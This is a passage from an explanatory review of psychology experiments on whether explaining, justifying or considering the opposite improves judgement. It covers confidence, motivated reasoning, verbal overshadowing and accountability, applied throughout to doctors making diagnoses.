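Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a more general explanation for one-sided reasoning in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. People therefore find arguments for their own side most easily, because those are the ones they need to persuade, and are more demanding about other people's arguments, to avoid being misled. The bias would then be a normal part of producing arguments, and discussion would correct it because people examine each other's arguments.

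The theory predicts that groups should do much better than individuals on problems that a good argument can settle. David Moshman and Molly Geil found this with the selection task in 1998. Of the groups of five or six students who discussed the problem, 75 per cent chose the right two cards, compared with only 9 per cent of students working alone. At that rate, a group of five or six has roughly a 40 per cent chance of including at least one person who can solve the task alone. The groups did considerably better than that, so they probably did more than adopt the answer of a member who already knew it. Both percentages are rough, though, because the study had only 32 students working alone and 20 groups.

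If Mercier and Sperber are right, merely asking a lone doctor to explain her diagnosis puts her in the worst position to test it. People are biased when they produce arguments, and nobody is there to evaluate hers. She would do better to argue with a colleague, or at least to judge someone else's argument for another diagnosis. Software that presented the best case for another diagnosis, such as pulmonary embolism, might serve the same purpose.

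The theory allows that reasoning alone can help, and some people do solve the selection task alone. In experiments by Isler and his colleagues, people who explained their answers alone also improved somewhat, though mistakes in puzzles are probably easier to spot than mistakes in a diagnosis.

### Does explaining an answer make people more confident?

People who collect reasons for an answer will probably become surer of it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) with general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and then gave the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that it was right.

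In the first experiment, volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way and ten more after listing all the reasons they could for and against each answer. They spent about three minutes on each question in the second set and listed about three reasons on average. In the second experiment, three groups answered 30 questions in the usual way. For another 30, after choosing each answer, one group wrote the best reason for it, another wrote the best reason against it, and the third wrote one of each.

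The calibration score in the table measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the share of answers they got right, and zero is ideal. Unlike Costa Filho and colleagues' index, it squares the difference at each level of confidence, so overconfidence at one level can't cancel underconfidence at another.

| Reasons people had to write | Correct answers, without v. with reasons | Average confidence, without v. with reasons | Calibration score, without v. with reasons |
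|---|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 62.4% v. 62.2% | 72.2% v. 71.6% | 0.020 v. 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 63.8% v. 65.3% | 71.3% v. 70.4% | 0.015 v. 0.009 |
| One for and one against | 64.5% v. 64.6% | 71.2% v. 70.3% | 0.012 v. 0.006 |
| All reasons for and against both answers | 62.9% v. 66.9% | 72.0% v. 69.7% | 0.022 v. 0.005 |

Writing a supporting reason didn't make people more confident and had almost no other effect. Koriat and colleagues suggest that this is because people already think of supporting reasons when they judge whether they are right. If so, a doctor who is simply asked to explain her diagnosis will mostly write down what she has already thought. This may do no harm, but it gives her little reason to reconsider.

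Calibration scores improved by 0.006 both when people gave a contrary reason and when they gave one supporting and one contrary reason. The improvement was statistically significant only in the first group, but the two groups may not really differ. Koriat and colleagues found the discrepancy puzzling and noted that people who gave both kinds of reason often wrote contrary reasons that merely qualified the supporting ones.

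The full list had the clearest effect. The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, because people became less confident and got more questions right. The improvement in accuracy would matter more for diagnosis, but the four-point rise was not significant.

Part of the benefit of listing reasons on both sides could come from the extra time it takes, as it could in many of the medical experiments. Koriat and colleagues doubt that extra effort explains the improvement, since writing a supporting reason also takes effort and didn't help. But writing one reason takes much less effort than searching for reasons on both sides for three minutes.

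People also made little use of the contrary reasons they had found. When they listed everything, their confidence correlated highly with how strong they thought the first reason for their answer was (0.66), but hardly at all with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02) or for the other answer (0.00). Listing contrary reasons seems to have lowered confidence in general without helping people tell which of their answers were doubtful. Something similar may have happened to Costa Filho and colleagues' students, who listed the features that didn't fit and were still far too confident on the hardest images.

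Explaining an answer can raise people's confidence in it when they haven't already settled on it. In a research review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler found that people who explain why something might be true, or imagine that it is, usually come to think it more likely, even when researchers chose the possibility for them. He proposes that people must temporarily assume the possibility is true, which changes how they see the problem, interpret the evidence and look for more. They may then find it hard to return to a neutral view.

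These findings are compatible. Someone who has chosen "ancient Rome" has already looked at the question from that point of view, so explaining the choice adds little. A medical student with no opinion about a case may be more affected if her teacher asks, "Why might this be pneumonia?" She could end up believing that the patient has pneumonia more strongly than the evidence warrants, even though the question doesn't assert it. Asking her to explain two or three possible diagnoses in turn would reduce this risk.

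### When people want a particular answer

The people in Koriat's experiments had no reason to prefer any particular answer about where the Sabines lived. When people want a particular answer to be true, asking them for reasons can make their judgement more biased. Christensen reports this effect among Danish city councillors in *Justification Requirements as a Debiasing Measure Against Motivated Interpretations of Factual Information?* (2018). The effect is an example of motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach a conclusion they want.

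Councillors and ordinary citizens saw a table showing how many users of two elderly care providers were satisfied or dissatisfied, and had to say which provider did better. In one version, the municipal provider had 83 satisfied users and 17 dissatisfied, while the private provider had 127 and 43. The private provider had more satisfied users, but the municipal one satisfied a larger share of its users (83 per cent against 75). In other versions, the two providers' figures were swapped.

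When the table called the providers only "A" and "B", political views made no significant difference to the answers. When it called them municipal and private, people were more likely to answer correctly if the facts suited their views on public services. Some people were also told beforehand that they would have to write an argument they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The percentages below are estimates for people whose views most conflicted or most agreed with the correct answer.

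| | Correct answer contradicts their views | Correct answer supports their views | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Councillors, justification | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Citizens, justification | 47% | 81% | 34 |

Asking for an argument made councillors significantly more biased. It seemed to make citizens less biased, though that result was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The effect differed significantly between the two groups.

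A lack of effort can't easily explain the councillors' result. In a related experiment about schools, councillors who had to justify their judgement spent 29.3 seconds reading the information, compared with 24.3 seconds for those who didn't. According to Christensen's dissertation, *Let's look at the facts*, councillors also became more biased when they received five pieces of evidence that pointed the same way instead of one. They may have found the larger table too much to work through and fallen back on their political views.

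Political experience seems to have mattered. The request had no effect on councillors in their first year, but it increased bias among those who had served for five years or more. These experienced councillors tended to base their arguments on the satisfaction figures when the figures suited their views, and more often turned to other matters, such as the staff's education, when they didn't. This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers hadn't designed the experiment to compare newcomers with veterans.

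A doctor has no political reason to prefer pneumonia to an embolism, so she is probably more like the citizens than the councillors. But if she has already told the family that it is pneumonia, started antibiotics or defended the diagnosis to a colleague, she has something to lose by changing her mind, and asking her to justify the diagnosis could make her defend it more skilfully. Asking before she has committed herself should reduce this risk.

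### Asking for reasons on the other side

If people tend to find reasons for their own answer, an obvious remedy is to ask them for reasons against it. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a version of this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better done and became more extreme in their views.

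The researchers told some people to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this didn't help. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second group no longer favoured the study that agreed with their views. They may not have tried any harder to be fair, but they had a specific way to check whether they were.

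The same method reduces hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted the outcome. According to Koriat and colleagues, Fischhoff found that urging people to work harder or warning them about the bias didn't reduce it, but having them write briefly how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced it greatly. Roese and Vohs (2012) also conclude in a review that considering other possible causes of an outcome can reduce hindsight bias. They link the bias to fixing on one cause and to general overconfidence.

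In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart (1988) gave a case history to 194 neuropsychologists, clinicians who assess how brain disorders affect thinking and behaviour. One group estimated the probability of each of three diagnoses. The others learned that a particular diagnosis was correct and estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing this. Some people in each group also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

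Fewer of the neuropsychologists showed hindsight bias when they had to give these reasons. They wrote only about one sentence per diagnosis, so the task was much shorter than full structured reflection. They also gave reasons for the diagnosis they believed to be correct, so they didn't have to argue against it.

This result is most relevant to doctors who review a past case. A doctor who learns that the man with the sore calf had an embolism may think she would never have missed it. If she first has to explain why pneumonia was plausible, she may judge her colleague more fairly and recognise that she could make the same mistake. But Arkes and colleagues supplied the three diagnoses and measured how knowing the answer distorted people's estimates. They didn't test whether giving reasons for each diagnosis helps clinicians find the right one.

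*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) recommends considering the opposite as a remedy for "narrow thinking". People can think hard and still miss important considerations if it doesn't occur to them that something is missing. In one study the paper describes, business students listed their objectives in choosing a summer internship and then saw a master list that included other people's ideas. On average they ticked 15 objectives as relevant, but had thought of only about half of these themselves.

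Soll and colleagues also discuss a variant in which people imagine that they are in the future and their plan has failed, then explain why. People tend to think of causes that don't occur to them when they only ask what might go wrong. For a diagnosis, the prompt might be, "It is next week, and this turned out not to be pneumonia. What was it?" The doctor has to assume for a moment that she was wrong, so the effect that Koehler described works to her advantage. Soll and colleagues say the method needs more research, and their examples concern projects and investments.

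Another of their methods is less suited to diagnosis. People estimate a quantity, assume that their estimate is wrong, estimate it again and average the two, which is usually better than trying to pick the more accurate one. A doctor can't average pneumonia and an embolism, so she has to choose between them. The students in Dublin often chose wrongly even when the correct diagnosis was on their list.

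Considering the opposite has therefore done more to reduce bias and overconfidence than to increase the number of correct answers. Neither the full list nor the single contrary reason significantly improved accuracy in Koriat's experiments. In the Bern trial, physicians who listed contrary findings improved no more than those who listed supporting ones. Being less sure of a wrong diagnosis can still help if it leads a doctor to order another test or ask for advice. Participants in most of these experiments could do neither, so accuracy alone may understate the benefit.

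### When contrary reasons are hard to find

People find it much harder to argue against their own answers than for them. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, 11 of the 66 people who had to write a contrary reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. A hospital that adds a box for "findings against" to its forms can expect some doctors to leave it empty or fill it with supporting findings.

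This difficulty can also make people more confident. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, told people how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended, and asked them to list either two or ten ways it might have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the task hard and showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two, even though they listed more alternatives. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that no other outcome was very likely.

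The same could happen to a doctor who has to list ten reasons why her patient might not have pneumonia. After listing the missing cough, the fast pulse and the sore calf, she might struggle to think of a fourth and conclude that the case for pneumonia is strong. Yet the sore calf alone should have made her consider an embolism. The people who made full lists for Koriat and colleagues didn't have to reach a particular number. A form could likewise ask for the strongest finding against the diagnosis and make any others optional.

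## When does putting reasons into words disrupt good judgement?

Asking for reasons can make a judgement worse if the best reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a melanoma because the whole mole looks wrong, or because it resembles one she removed last year. If she has to explain herself, she will probably mention its size and colour, which are easier to describe. If she then gives those features too much weight, she may talk herself out of a correct diagnosis.

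Psychologists have found in several experiments, mostly on taste or memory, that putting reasons into words can disrupt good judgement. There is much less evidence that this happens in diagnosis.

### Jams, courses and advertisements

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Some students first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, the average correlation with the experts was 0.55 among students who just tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 among those who gave reasons.

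In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. One group analysed their reasons, and another evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew students' attention to criteria that weren't the best ones, while evaluating every attribute made their opinions more moderate, so that good and bad courses seemed more alike.

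Structured reflection also makes people consider many features of several options. A doctor who lists findings for and against three diagnoses may end up thinking all three are about equally likely. This could be one reason the students in Dublin often listed the correct diagnosis but then chose another, though they may have known too little to choose well.

Liking a jam that experts dislike isn't a mistake in the way that missing an embolism is. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore measured how satisfied people were later with their own choice. Students chose a poster to take home, and about three weeks later those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. But in a study of a more consequential choice, which college to attend, Kmett, Arkes and Jones (1999) found that high-school students were more satisfied if they had used a decision aid that made them state their reasons.

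The kind of task may explain the difference. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) gave people one task that seemed to suit intuition, judging how much other people would like some advertisements, and one that seemed to suit analysis, estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons made the judgements of advertisements worse and the factual estimates better.

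This makes sense, because knowing that the Amazon crosses most of South America helps someone estimate its length, but it is harder to find such a useful reason why strangers will like an advertisement. Diagnosis includes both kinds of task. Working out what could cause both chest pain and a sore calf is more like estimating the length of a river, while recognising a rash at a glance may be more like judging an advertisement.

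### How reliable are these effects?

McMackin and Slovic's result with advertisements supports the jam study, but with only 49 students, the difference between correlations of 0.55 and 0.11 is a very rough estimate of the effect's size.

Researchers have tested a related effect on memory much more thoroughly. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that people who had described a face in words were worse at recognising it later. They called this verbal overshadowing, because the description seemed to interfere with the visual memory. In their best-known experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

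Many laboratories later repeated that experiment for a *Registered Replication Report* (2014), following a plan fixed in advance. Describing the robber 20 minutes after the video reduced correct identifications by 16 percentage points, but describing him straight away reduced them by only 4. The effect is therefore real, though probably smaller than the first experiment suggested, and it depends heavily on timing.

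The theory of deliberation without attention makes the bolder claim that people decide better after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. That claim has held up less well, and *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* cites several failed attempts to reproduce the effect. Even if conscious thought is generally useful, giving reasons might still distort some judgements.

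### Reasons make a match look better

A doctor who diagnoses by recognition judges how well her patient matches a disease or an earlier case. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) studied a similar judgement with pairs of short stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

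This story can be paired with one that has the same plot but different characters, in which a country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. It can also be paired with a story that has similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with those feathers. The first pair is the better analogy, although the second looks more alike on the surface.

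In the first experiment, 72 students rated how sound the match was between the stories in each of 12 pairs, from 1 to 5. Before each rating, some students spent three minutes writing their reasons, some wrote down what they remembered of the first story, and some did a crossword. The second experiment, with 128 people and eight pairs, added a group that gave its ratings without delay.

| Average rating | Experiment 1: crossword v. reasons | Experiment 2: crossword v. reasons |
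|---|---|---|
| Same plot, different characters | 3.5 v. 3.9 | 3.9 v. 3.9 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 3.0 v. 3.6 | 2.8 v. 3.5 |

Writing reasons raised the ratings across all types of story, with effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.60. What people wrote may explain the increase. In the first experiment, they listed an average of 45.7 similarities over the 12 pairs and only 7.1 differences. They wrote mostly about single events, such as an attack, and seldom about how the events fitted together. When they mentioned the plot, they were usually vague, for example saying only that the themes were the same.

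Writing reasons also seemed to make people worse at telling good analogies from superficial ones. But Sieck and colleagues estimate that this loss was small, and the weight people gave to the plot fell significantly only in the second experiment. The evidence for higher ratings is stronger, though giving reasons may not explain the whole increase, because people who only wrote down the first story also gave somewhat higher ratings than the control groups.

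A doctor who explains that fever, chest pain and a shadow on the X-ray all fit pneumonia is also listing similarities, which could make the match seem better than it is. The people who read the stories wrote their reasons before giving a rating, so the result applies best to a doctor who hasn't yet settled on a diagnosis. They also couldn't look back at the stories while they wrote, whereas a doctor can usually reread the notes.

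### Do people switch from examples to rules?

Giving reasons may disrupt recognition by changing how people reach their judgements. A teacher can grade an essay by weighing its argument, style and evidence, or by recalling similar essays and the grades they received. Psychologists call the first strategy cue abstraction and the second exemplar memory. A rule ("the argument counts most") is easier to give as a reason than a vague resemblance to an essay from last year, so a teacher who has to justify her grades might start to rely on rules.

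Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017), tested this idea directly. People learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50. The bugs differed in the length of their legs, antennae and wings and in their number of spots, and each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In one experiment, the poison level followed a simple sum:

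y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the values of the four features. Raising the first feature by one always adds 4 to the poison level, so people can learn how much each feature counts. In the other experiment, the features also multiplied one another:

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

Now the effect of the first feature depends on the second and third. Raising the first by one adds about 0.5 if the other two are both 0, but more than 6 if they are both 5. Few people could work out this formula, so they do better to remember individual bugs and judge new ones by how similar they are.

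The researchers predicted that having to justify their answers would push people towards rules in both experiments. This should help when the features are simply added and hurt when they are multiplied.

Everyone made 250 practice judgements and learned the correct answer after each. In the justification groups, people also had to explain 20 of these judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. They gave each explanation straight after the judgement and didn't know in advance which judgements they would be asked about. They had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if another person could use their explanation to come close to their estimate. Finally, everyone judged 15 new bugs four times each, without giving explanations or getting feedback.

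The researchers inferred each person's strategy by checking whether a rule or remembered examples better predicted the answers.

| | Multiplied features (144 people) | Simple sum (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of justification | More use of rules, lower accuracy | More consistent use of rules, higher accuracy |
| People using rules, control v. justification | 43.8% v. 49.0% | 87.3% v. 78.2% |
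| Average error on new bugs, control v. justification | 5.5 v. 6.2 | 5.8 v. 6.2 |

Neither prediction came true. When the features were multiplied, slightly more people in the justification group used rules, but the data were about 500 times as likely if the groups didn't differ in strategy as if they did. The data were also between five and six times as likely if the groups didn't differ in accuracy. A third group in this experiment, who had to say how much each feature contributed to their estimate, did about as well as the others. When the features were simply added, the results were strong evidence against any improvement from justification.

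The people who justified their judgements made slightly larger errors on the new bugs in both experiments. The differences are small and could easily be due to chance, but the results don't rule out a little harm. Harm is especially hard to rule out for the simple sum, where the main analysis of accuracy on new bugs tested only whether justification helped.

Justifying a judgement made people slightly less confident in it, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but their confidence was back to normal on the next judgement. People who gave better reasons were no more accurate than the rest, and many people wrote only about superficial features of the bugs.

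Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that 20 explanations in 250 judgements may have been too few to change people's habits. Stronger pressure has sometimes had an effect. In an experiment by DeCaro and colleagues (2011), filming people while they learned to sort objects made them worse at learning categories that are hard to put into words, but not categories with a simple rule. However, filming also makes people feel watched, and it doesn't require them to explain anything.

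People in the experiments explained each judgement after making it, so the results can't show whether explaining first would have changed that judgement. But they suggest that doctors who occasionally have to explain a diagnosis will keep relying on remembered patients.

### When the pattern has exceptions

Explaining can also mislead people who are still learning what to look for. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder argue that people who try to explain something look for a broad pattern that accounts for it. This helps when the pattern is reliable, but it can lead them to neglect exceptions.

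In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could succeed by memorising ten colours. They could also notice that one type suited cold places and the other hot ones. For half the people this pattern always held, and for the other half two of the ten vehicles broke it. After each answer, people learned the correct type. Some then had to explain why the vehicle might belong to that type, while others only said aloud whatever they were thinking.

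When the pattern had exceptions, 52 per cent of those who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly in 15 rounds, compared with 25 per cent of those who only thought aloud. The people who explained had learned more about climate and less about colour. When the pattern was reliable, they learned slightly faster than the others, but the difference was not significant.

In the second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. The comparison group expected to explain the individuals' behaviour later but didn't do so while learning. Again, explaining increased errors when the patterns had exceptions (d = 0.54) and made no significant difference when they didn't. People who explained made more mistakes about the exceptions in particular, and still did in the fifth and last round.

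The vehicle task was especially hard for people who looked for patterns. Only the colours were fully reliable. A different pair of features could change places in each round, so nobody could learn the climate pattern and then memorise its two exceptions.

Explaining is more useful when a perfect rule exists. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, showed people eight imaginary creatures that ate either flies or crabs. An obvious rule based on where the creatures lived correctly predicted the diets of six, and a subtler rule based on the direction of their snouts predicted all eight. People who had to explain each creature's diet found the subtler rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts, though the difference was only just significant in the second of two experiments.

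Most rules in medicine have exceptions. A heart attack usually causes chest pain, for example, but not always. A student who explains one typical case after another might learn the usual pattern but overlook the exceptions. However, these experiments measured what people learned from many examples. They may not apply to a doctor explaining a single diagnosis, who has usually learned the pattern already.

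### Skin lesions and X-rays

If explaining disrupts recognition, the harm should be easiest to find in specialties that rely on images. Doctors who read images use memories of particular cases. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) found that doctors diagnosed skin conditions more accurately when they had recently seen a similar picture of the same condition.

Very few experiments directly test whether explaining an image makes people diagnose it less accurately. None of those described here asked experienced dermatologists or radiologists to diagnose images with and without a bare request to explain.

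The closest evidence shows little sign of harm. In a study by Costa Filho and colleagues, students became slightly more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions after listing the visual features for and against each diagnosis. Other students did better with heart tracings when they checked the features after naming a diagnosis. But these students may have had little skill in recognition to disrupt, and both groups followed more detailed instructions than "explain your diagnosis".

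Putting reasons into words may also do less harm with medical images than with faces or jams. A radiologist can keep looking at an X-ray while she describes it, whereas the witnesses to the robbery had only their memories. She has also learned a precise vocabulary for what she sees.

Training may also protect experts. In a wine experiment by Melcher and Schooler (1996), describing a wine made untrained regular drinkers worse at recognising it later, but it didn't harm trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. The untrained regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe. If this applies to medicine, the people most at risk may be trainees who have seen enough rashes to recognise many of them but can't yet say what distinguishes one from another.

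A trainee like this could write down her diagnosis before she explains it, so that she can compare her first impression with her reasons instead of letting the reasons replace it. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, explaining an answer after committing to it didn't improve answers to puzzles, so writing the diagnosis first might also remove some of the benefit of explaining. Nobody seems to have tested which order works better for images.

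## Does it matter who will read the explanation?

People who give reasons usually give them to someone, so it is hard to tell whether giving reasons or having an audience changed their thinking. But a doctor can write an explanation that nobody will read, or expect to defend a diagnosis to a colleague without writing anything. Psychologists have separated the two in some experiments and found that expecting an audience can make people think more carefully, but mainly when they don't know the audience's views and haven't yet made up their own minds.

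An audience might make a doctor work harder, which could improve her diagnosis. It might also make her cautious, so that she writes something vague or orders a scan she doesn't think the patient needs. And if she just agrees with her consultant, her diagnosis can't be better than the consultant's.

### Knowing in time

In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had people read evidence from a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their view gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify it did not, and they also remembered the evidence better, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989). People who learned they would have to justify their view only after reading the evidence still gave too much weight to what they had read first.

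Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, measured accuracy directly. People saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. One group knew its predictions would be anonymous. Another learned before seeing the first 16 answers that it would have to justify its predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The people who knew in advance predicted more accurately than either of the other groups, and their confidence was more realistic. Learning afterwards did not improve accuracy or make confidence more realistic.

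Both accountable groups faced the same demand and knew about it by the time they made their predictions, so the demand alone can't explain the difference between them. People who expect questions seem to take in the evidence differently, perhaps by paying more attention to answers that don't fit. The group that found out later had probably already formed an impression.

A doctor also reaches a box marked "Explain your diagnosis" at the bottom of a form after taking the history and looking at the X-ray. But a doctor who fills in the same form every day knows the question is coming, so a routine prompt might work as an advance warning if she believes somebody reads the answers.

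### What kind of audience helps?

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and concluded that an audience is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people expect it before they form an opinion and don't know its views, and when it cares about accuracy and is interested in how people reach a judgement rather than in a specific outcome. It also helps if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

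*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment on how people respond when they know the audience's views or have already committed themselves. In it, 325 people gave their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions, on tape, to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know.

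Everyone wrote down their thoughts on each issue, so differences between these groups must come from the audience, not the writing. Some did this before stating their position and others afterwards. Raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, where 1 means seeing only one side of an issue and 3 means recognising different sides without relating them.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts before position | Complexity, thoughts after position | Position when thoughts came first (1 to 7, higher is more liberal) |
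|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.8 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.7 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.5 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.4 |

People who were going to face someone with unknown views, and who wrote their thoughts first, had the most complex thoughts, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections. But their average of 2.05 was well below 3, so many of them considered little of the other side. More complex thoughts about the death penalty aren't necessarily more accurate, because the question has no agreed answer.

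People who knew the audience's views moved their own position towards them, but only if they wrote their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic. They suggest that these people had tried to see the issue as the audience would. A resident who sincerely tries to think like her consultant might come to agree in the same way, without feeling that she has given in.

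An audience can also influence how people reason. *Do the Right Thing*, an article about managers, gives the example of an advertising agency where the research department is likely to favour analysis, while the creative department is likely to favour empathy and personal judgement. Managers who have to justify themselves may adopt the style their own department prefers.

One remedy is for the audience to withhold its opinion. In an earlier essay, also called *Accountability*, Tetlock recommended research on "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organisation argue for different options without knowing their leaders' views. A consultant could do something similar by hearing the resident's reasoning before hinting at her own opinion.

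Telling people early that they will have an audience isn't enough if they commit themselves to a position before they think. The third column of the table shows that, among people who had already stated a position, those who expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts than those who expected no audience. They concentrated on why they were right, even though they had known about the conversation from the start, unlike the people in the earlier experiments who found out late.

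Stating a position anonymously did not make people's thoughts simpler. A doctor who privately notes a provisional diagnosis may therefore stay more open to changing it than one who has announced it on a ward round. The pressure to stand by an announced diagnosis may be greater when the doctor's job is at stake. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

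Some audiences also want something other than the right answer. Negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, probably because they want to look tough. Similarly, a doctor who writes her reasons mainly with a lawsuit in mind might choose the diagnosis easiest to defend.

### Careful thought about the wrong details

A neutral audience can make judgements worse when some of the information is irrelevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert at a university where the typical average was about 3.0. Some participants knew only how many hours he studied each week (either 3 or 31). Others also read irrelevant details, such as his playing tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Half of the participants expected an interview about how they had used the information.

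| Average distance of the prediction from 3.0 | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |

People gave the study hours less weight when they also had irrelevant details to consider, and this effect was much larger when they expected an interview. They tried to find meaning in every detail. One person thought that Robert never having dated anyone for more than two months was a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades.

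Caution can't explain these results. When people knew only the study hours, those who expected an interview made predictions just as far from the average as those who didn't. When they had more relevant evidence, those who expected an interview made more extreme predictions. Tetlock and Boettger found a similar pattern in a second task, although each group had only about 20 people.

Patients' notes contain many irrelevant details too. A doctor who expects questions about anything in them may be more likely to notice the sore calf, but also more likely to build a theory around an old knee injury. Knowing which findings matter would protect her from that mistake, which is another reason an audience may help experienced doctors more than students.

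### Answering for the method or for the result

A supervisor can hold a resident responsible for how she reached a diagnosis (process accountability) or only for whether it was right (outcome accountability). In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two by having people judge other people's attitudes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock report in their 2014 review, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, that people who had to answer for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it gives people a reason to succeed but no guidance on how. However, Hoffmann and colleagues note that answering for the method also led people to use irrelevant information more often, as Tetlock and Boettger's results would suggest.

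Patil and colleagues doubt that such results apply to real workplaces. In most laboratory experiments, people didn't know which methods the researchers approved of, so they had to find one that almost anyone would accept. Hospitals often have official guidelines, and a doctor who must show that she followed one may do so even if it doesn't suit the patient.

The experiments may also have compared a friendly form of process accountability with an unfriendly form of outcome accountability. People accountable for their method usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. People accountable for results often got only a bonus for being right. Patil and colleagues argue that small changes in wording could matter for the same reason. For example, "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious, while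 "justify your views" sounds like an accusation.

The kind of task also matters. Three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that people made better judgements when they had to answer for their method than when they had to answer for the result, but only on tasks where they could simply add up the clues, not where the clues interacted. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from justification on either kind of task, but they compared it with no accountability at all. Both findings could be right if answering for results makes people's judgements worse.

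Outcome accountability did better in a much longer test. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to answer for their method, their results or both while they forecast world events for ten months. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. A forecaster's score was the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst.

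The average forecast of people accountable for their results scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for those accountable for both results and method and 0.33 for those accountable only for their method. On yes-or-no questions, the difference between 0.28 and 0.33 is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 63 per cent chance and always giving it a 59 per cent chance. The gap also grew over time.

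Forecasters held accountable for results received an accuracy score whenever a question's outcome became known, about three times a month. Those held accountable for their method also learned the outcomes, but saw their accuracy scores only at the end. Some of the first group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback. A doctor often never learns what happened to a patient she sent home, so holding her accountable for results may teach her much less.

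Chang and colleagues also found that forecasters who were not accountable to anyone did considerably worse (0.41) than a comparison group that was accountable for results (0.28). This is weaker evidence that accountability helps than it seems, because the first group had also received no training or feedback.

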